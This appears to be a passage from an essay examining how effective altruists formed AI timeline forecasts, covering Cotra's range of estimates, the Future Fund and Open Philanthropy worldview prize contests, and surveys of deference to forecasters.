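What the headline figures left out was mainly how far apart Cotra's own alternatives were:

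| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra thought one could reasonably defend a probability of transformative AI by 2036 anywhere from about 2% to about 45%. The range shows how much the answer depends on inputs she had to choose by judgement. As Wildeford noted, it is not a formal confidence interval.

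In his summary of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, Karnofsky told readers that her method gave a wide range of estimates, and he included a chart of them. But he reported the chance that AI would transform the world by 2036 as "more than 10%". This is correct for Cotra's best guess, but it sounds like a minimum, and her estimates ranged from 2% on conservative assumptions to 45% on aggressive ones. A student choosing a doctorate could more or less ignore a 2% chance, but hardly a 45% chance.

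All of Cotra's settings in the table make transformative AI more likely than not this century, so readers who accepted her method and worked through it separately would still have agreed about that. But they should have disagreed widely about the chance of it arriving by 2036. If a hundred people had used her spreadsheet and nearly all had ended up near 18% by 2036, the most likely explanation would be that they had kept her settings instead of entering their own values, as Kokotajlo did.

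Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of effective altruists for their own forecasts, but a few insiders published theirs. Nick Beckstead, a former Open Philanthropy programme officer who ran the FTX Future Fund, gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. Interpolating between Cotra's best guesses for 2036 and the early 2050s gives roughly 30%, so he had not simply copied her. In 2023, a panel of Open Philanthropy staff disagreed considerably, with estimates ranging from about 10% to about 45% for the same date.

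Forecasts with different numbers can still rely on the same few sources. Beckstead mentioned reports by Carlsmith, Davidson and Cotra when explaining his estimate, and recommended a piece by Karnofsky that brought much of this work together. He said he cited Open Philanthropy so heavily because he thought its work was great and he knew it well. If Carlsmith had badly misjudged the brain's computing power, the mistake could have affected the forecasts of Cotra, Karnofsky and Beckstead, and a reader who counted them as three independent authorities would have been too confident.

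### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Both funders offered money to people who could show that they were wrong. The Future Fund went first, on 23 September 2022. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, wrote that their interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that other people had not scrutinised enough. They thought it really possible that the whole subject was "a misguided sideshow", or that they should focus on it even more. They published Beckstead's probabilities and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of them far enough:

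| Claim | Starting probability | Prize for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and humanity dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. A company that runs forecasting projects would choose a jury of superforecasters, who could recommend smaller prizes for entrants the fund had passed over. Beckstead and colleagues admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge a mistake.

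They also listed the "Most Important Century" series first among three works to read on the dangers of AI, and said it was the kind of standard reference that would have earned $200,000. So within about a year, another large funder was treating the essays as an authority, though given Beckstead's background, that funder was hardly independent.

FTX collapsed in November, before the December deadline, and Beckstead added a note saying the fund would probably never pay the prizes. The fund's staff had resigned, so nobody can know whether any entry would have changed its grants. The *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page on the AI Alignment Forum still lists some of the critiques, including Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

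Open Philanthropy (2022) had already said that it would run a successor contest, and Open Philanthropy (2023) published the rules the following March. The contest offered $225,000 across six prizes for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability of catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. The anonymous judges included global health staff. Their initial estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Two-thirds of the marks depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

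There were 135 entries. The winners, as listed by Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, were mostly sceptical:

| Prize | Winning entries |
|---|---|
| $50,000 each | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow on why financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years; Pope on why evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its alignment |
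| $37,500 each | Wheaton on why AI is unlikely to deceive its developers by default; Freitas-Groff on estimating the risk of takeover from comparable past events |
| $25,000 each | Cohen on why AI trained to imitate people is probably safe; Bates on how uncertainty about each step affects estimates of the overall risk |

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters estimated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

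Only one of the six winners of the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest was about timing. This disappointed Ted Sanders, whose own entry on timing, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, had drawn 92 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to the contest page. Other serious entries got almost no discussion there. One commenter pointed to an entry with a single comment, Marius Hobbhahn's detailed case that Bio Anchors should lead to earlier dates. Hobbhahn knew the report he was criticizing well, since he had been one of its reviewers.

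When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view and that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". He added that it wasn't surprising for the best challenges to be more sceptical than the judges. Another reader asked for examples of judges who had changed their minds. The announcement contains no examples, and it gives no probabilities from after the contest to compare with those in the rules. Judges may move very little because they have already considered the objections, or because they are attached to their opinions. Publishing the panel's estimates from before and after the contest would have shown how much the judges moved, and a short explanation from each judge might have shown why.

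The contests are good evidence that the funders were open to criticism. They published their probabilities and paid strangers to argue against them, which funders who wanted only agreement would not do. Open Philanthropy also gave prizes to some essays whose conclusions the judges did not accept.

The Future Fund's prize offer also shows how settled the view had become. The fund offered $500,000 to be talked out of its assumptions about AI because it expected them to guide hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021, Karnofsky had been trying to persuade readers that his thesis did not need extraordinary proof. A year later, the fund started from a position close to that thesis, and critics had to argue against it. Davidson's report, which Beckstead cited, put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 20%, well below the 30% that would have won the prize. Beckstead started from that estimate and raised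 it, so an entrant would have had to argue him most of the way back down.

The contest questions also narrowed the debate. Entrants could dispute when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, but neither contest covered whether AI safety was a better use of money than bed nets. Someone who persuaded the Future Fund to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe from 15% to 7% would have won half a million dollars, but a longtermist could still rank AI first at 7%. $225,000 is about 0.3% of the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants for AI risk in 2022.

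Readers questioned the judges' choices. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued that people who expect AI to make them rich, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so interest rates should be high if markets expect such AI soon. Several commenters replied that low rates showed only that traders had not thought about AI. Matthew Barnett doubted the mechanism, because excitement about AI could make people save more to invest, which would lower rates. Although the prize rewarded disagreement with Open Philanthropy, Zach Stein-Perlman worried that people would defer to the funder's judgement and add winning essays to reading lists, including some he thought were weak.

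### Which experts people trusted

In the 2022 *EA Survey*, 46% of respondents disagreed that the community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics rather than embrace contrarian views, while 23% agreed. Highly engaged respondents were less willing to defer than others.

People who disagree with the statement might be thinking for themselves, but they could also have taken their contrarian views from someone else. One may have built a model of AI progress, while another may trust Cotra over a professor of economics. Karnofsky's doubts about whether any existing field had the right experts made it easier to trust insiders like Cotra.

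In the same survey, 46% of respondents agreed with longtermism and 37% opposed it, which is evidence against deference. Most of the movement's leaders favoured longtermist causes, so members who simply adopted their leaders' values would have been less divided. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to agree with longtermism, and also more likely to say they had learned a lot from people with different priorities. They may have found longtermism convincing on reflection or picked it up from colleagues, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

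*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a smaller survey from October 2022, in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the three people whose timelines they deferred to most. They could also name themselves, meaning that they relied on their own judgement. "Myself" and Cotra were the most common answers, each at least twice as common as any other. Karnofsky was in the next group, with Kokotajlo, Christiano and Yudkowsky.

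Cotra was a more important direct source of dates than Karnofsky. But his dates were close to hers, and some people who named her may have known her work only through his summary. Clarke grouped Cotra and Karnofsky with Christiano because their views depended on similar assumptions. The respondents did not all share one view, since Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky expected AI much sooner.

Clarke was surprised by how many people relied on their own judgement, and suspected that some had answered that way because it is "cool" to have a view of one's own. One respondent later admitted that they had probably overstated their independence. They wrote that they were mostly confused and had picked up beliefs from the people around them, including Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years. Clarke had also expected more people to defer to the surveys of AI researchers. These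 forum users therefore seem to have trusted insiders more than outside experts, which the larger survey could not show. But the 91 respondents volunteered through a forum post, so their answers cannot be generalized to the whole movement.

In 2022, forecasters expected AGI sooner than before, but it is hard to tell why. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for AGI went from 2055 when Karnofsky published *AI Timelines* in September 2021 to 2040 by late May 2022. Cotra announced her own change to 2040 that August. The Metaculus median changed before her announcement, so at least some people who followed the subject were responding to new AI systems or to one another. An effective altruist who changed from 2050 to 2040 that autumn could have been deferring to Cotra or responding to the evidence.

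### A survey that could tell the difference

Clarke's survey would test deference much better if respondents first gave their probability of transformative AI by 2036, 2060 and 2100, before seeing any forecaster mentioned. They would then say what they would have answered if they had not known anyone else's opinion. A large gap between the two answers would suggest deference, although people may not be able to separate them honestly.

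The survey should also ask whether people had read Karnofsky's summary, read Cotra's report, or changed the inputs in her spreadsheet. Asking which input Cotra had spent the least time on would help catch exaggeration. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* describes someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Bio Anchors without knowing whether they accept all its assumptions. A single question about deference would miss that this person chose the inputs but borrowed the model.

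The most useful addition would be an experiment. The researchers would randomly divide respondents into four groups and ask them all for their estimates again at the end. One group would first read some new evidence, such as a measurement showing that algorithms improve much faster than Cotra assumed, with no forecaster's reaction to it. Another would learn only that Cotra had changed her median, without her reasons. A third would get both, and the fourth neither. The results to look for are roughly these:

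| Respondent | Reads only the evidence | Learns only Cotra's new median |
|---|---|---|
| Has examined the forecast | Moves a lot | Moves a little |
| Defers to Cotra | Hardly moves | Moves a lot |
| Has a fixed opinion | Hardly moves | Hardly moves |

Even someone who has examined the forecast should adjust their own estimate a little on hearing that Cotra changed hers, because she probably had a reason. The clearest sign of deference would be respondents who adjusted their estimates because she did but ignored the evidence. Some might ignore the evidence only because they did not understand it, so the researchers would need to explain why it mattered without saying what date it implied.

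Clarke's 91 respondents would be too few to compare groups reliably. With about 23 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups' shares of people who changed their estimates could be as large as 29 percentage points. With the roughly 3,000 people who rated causes in the 2022 EA Survey, the margin would be about five points.
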